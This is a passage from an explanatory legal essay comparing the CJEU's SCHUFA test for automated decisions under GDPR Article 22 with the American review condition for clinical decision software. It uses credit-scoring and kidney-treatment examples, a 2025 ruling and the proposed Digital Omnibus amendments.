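The CJEU set no percentage threshold for when a lender draws strongly on a score. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same scores to two banks. The first refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The second also looks at their savings and jobs, and refuses 55. The score is probably a decision at the first bank but perhaps only advice at the second, even though SCHUFA calculated it the same way. A credit agency therefore has to know how lenders use its scores before it can tell which rules apply to it.

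Even a refusal rate of 97% would not prove that the score determined the outcome. Careful employees might study every application and still refuse nearly all of them because most of these applicants are bad risks. Cases where the other evidence contradicts the score would be more revealing, such as an applicant with large savings whose score is low because of an old unpaid bill. If the bank refuses those people too, its employees are adding little to the decision.

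Another criticism concerns the words "based solely on automated processing", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes as a long-standing concern. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result without thinking about it. The SCHUFA judgment partly addresses this, because it means a lender's involvement does not automatically turn an agency's score into mere advice. The outcome is less clear when a bank calculates its own score and its employee signs the refusal. The bank has the information that OQ's lender lacked, so part of the court's reasoning does not apply.

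### Later rulings and proposed changes

The CJEU returned to credit checks in February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency used their data. If the agency claims that this would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation. The ruling gives the person affected a review similar to the one American law requires for doctors, but only after the decision has been made.

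The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise among member states dropped a proposal that would have weakened the article. A later compromise, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions but clarifies the exception for contracts. An automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to justify automated refusals but would not change what counts as a decision.

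Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the European Parliament come next. In November, a coalition of campaign groups was still urging lawmakers to protect citizens' rights (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### Comparing the tests

The American review condition depends on whether the user can examine the basis of the advice, while the SCHUFA test depends on how far the output determines what happens. The two rules cover different activities, but applying both tests to the same programs shows that a program can meet either test without meeting the other.

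| Program and its use | Can the user review the basis? | Does the output largely determine the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney program whose users choose different options | Yes | No |
| Kidney program whose users almost always take the first option | Yes | Yes |
| Credit score with secret weights that a bank almost always follows | No | Yes |
| Credit score with secret weights that a bank treats as a minor factor | No | No |

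A company can apply the review condition before selling anything, because the condition concerns the software's intended purpose and the information it provides. But software can meet it even if no doctor ever reads the reasons. The SCHUFA test takes account of what users actually do, but this makes a program's legal position depend on people its developer does not control.

The tests also protect people in different ways. The American exemption relies on a doctor to protect the patient from bad advice. OQ could not rely on her lender in the same way, because the lender wanted to avoid bad loans and lost little when it wrongly refused an applicant. Showing the lender every weight in the formula would have satisfied a review condition, but might not have helped her get the loan.

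An employer can also change whether a program meets the SCHUFA test without changing the software. Suppose the hospital using the kidney program starts to record every case in which a specialist rejects the program's first option, and questions the specialist if the patient does badly. The specialists are then in the position Woods described, still responsible for the decision but no longer free in practice to disagree. Specialists who used to choose among four treatments may start taking the first one, and the program would then largely determine the treatment while still meeting all four American conditions.
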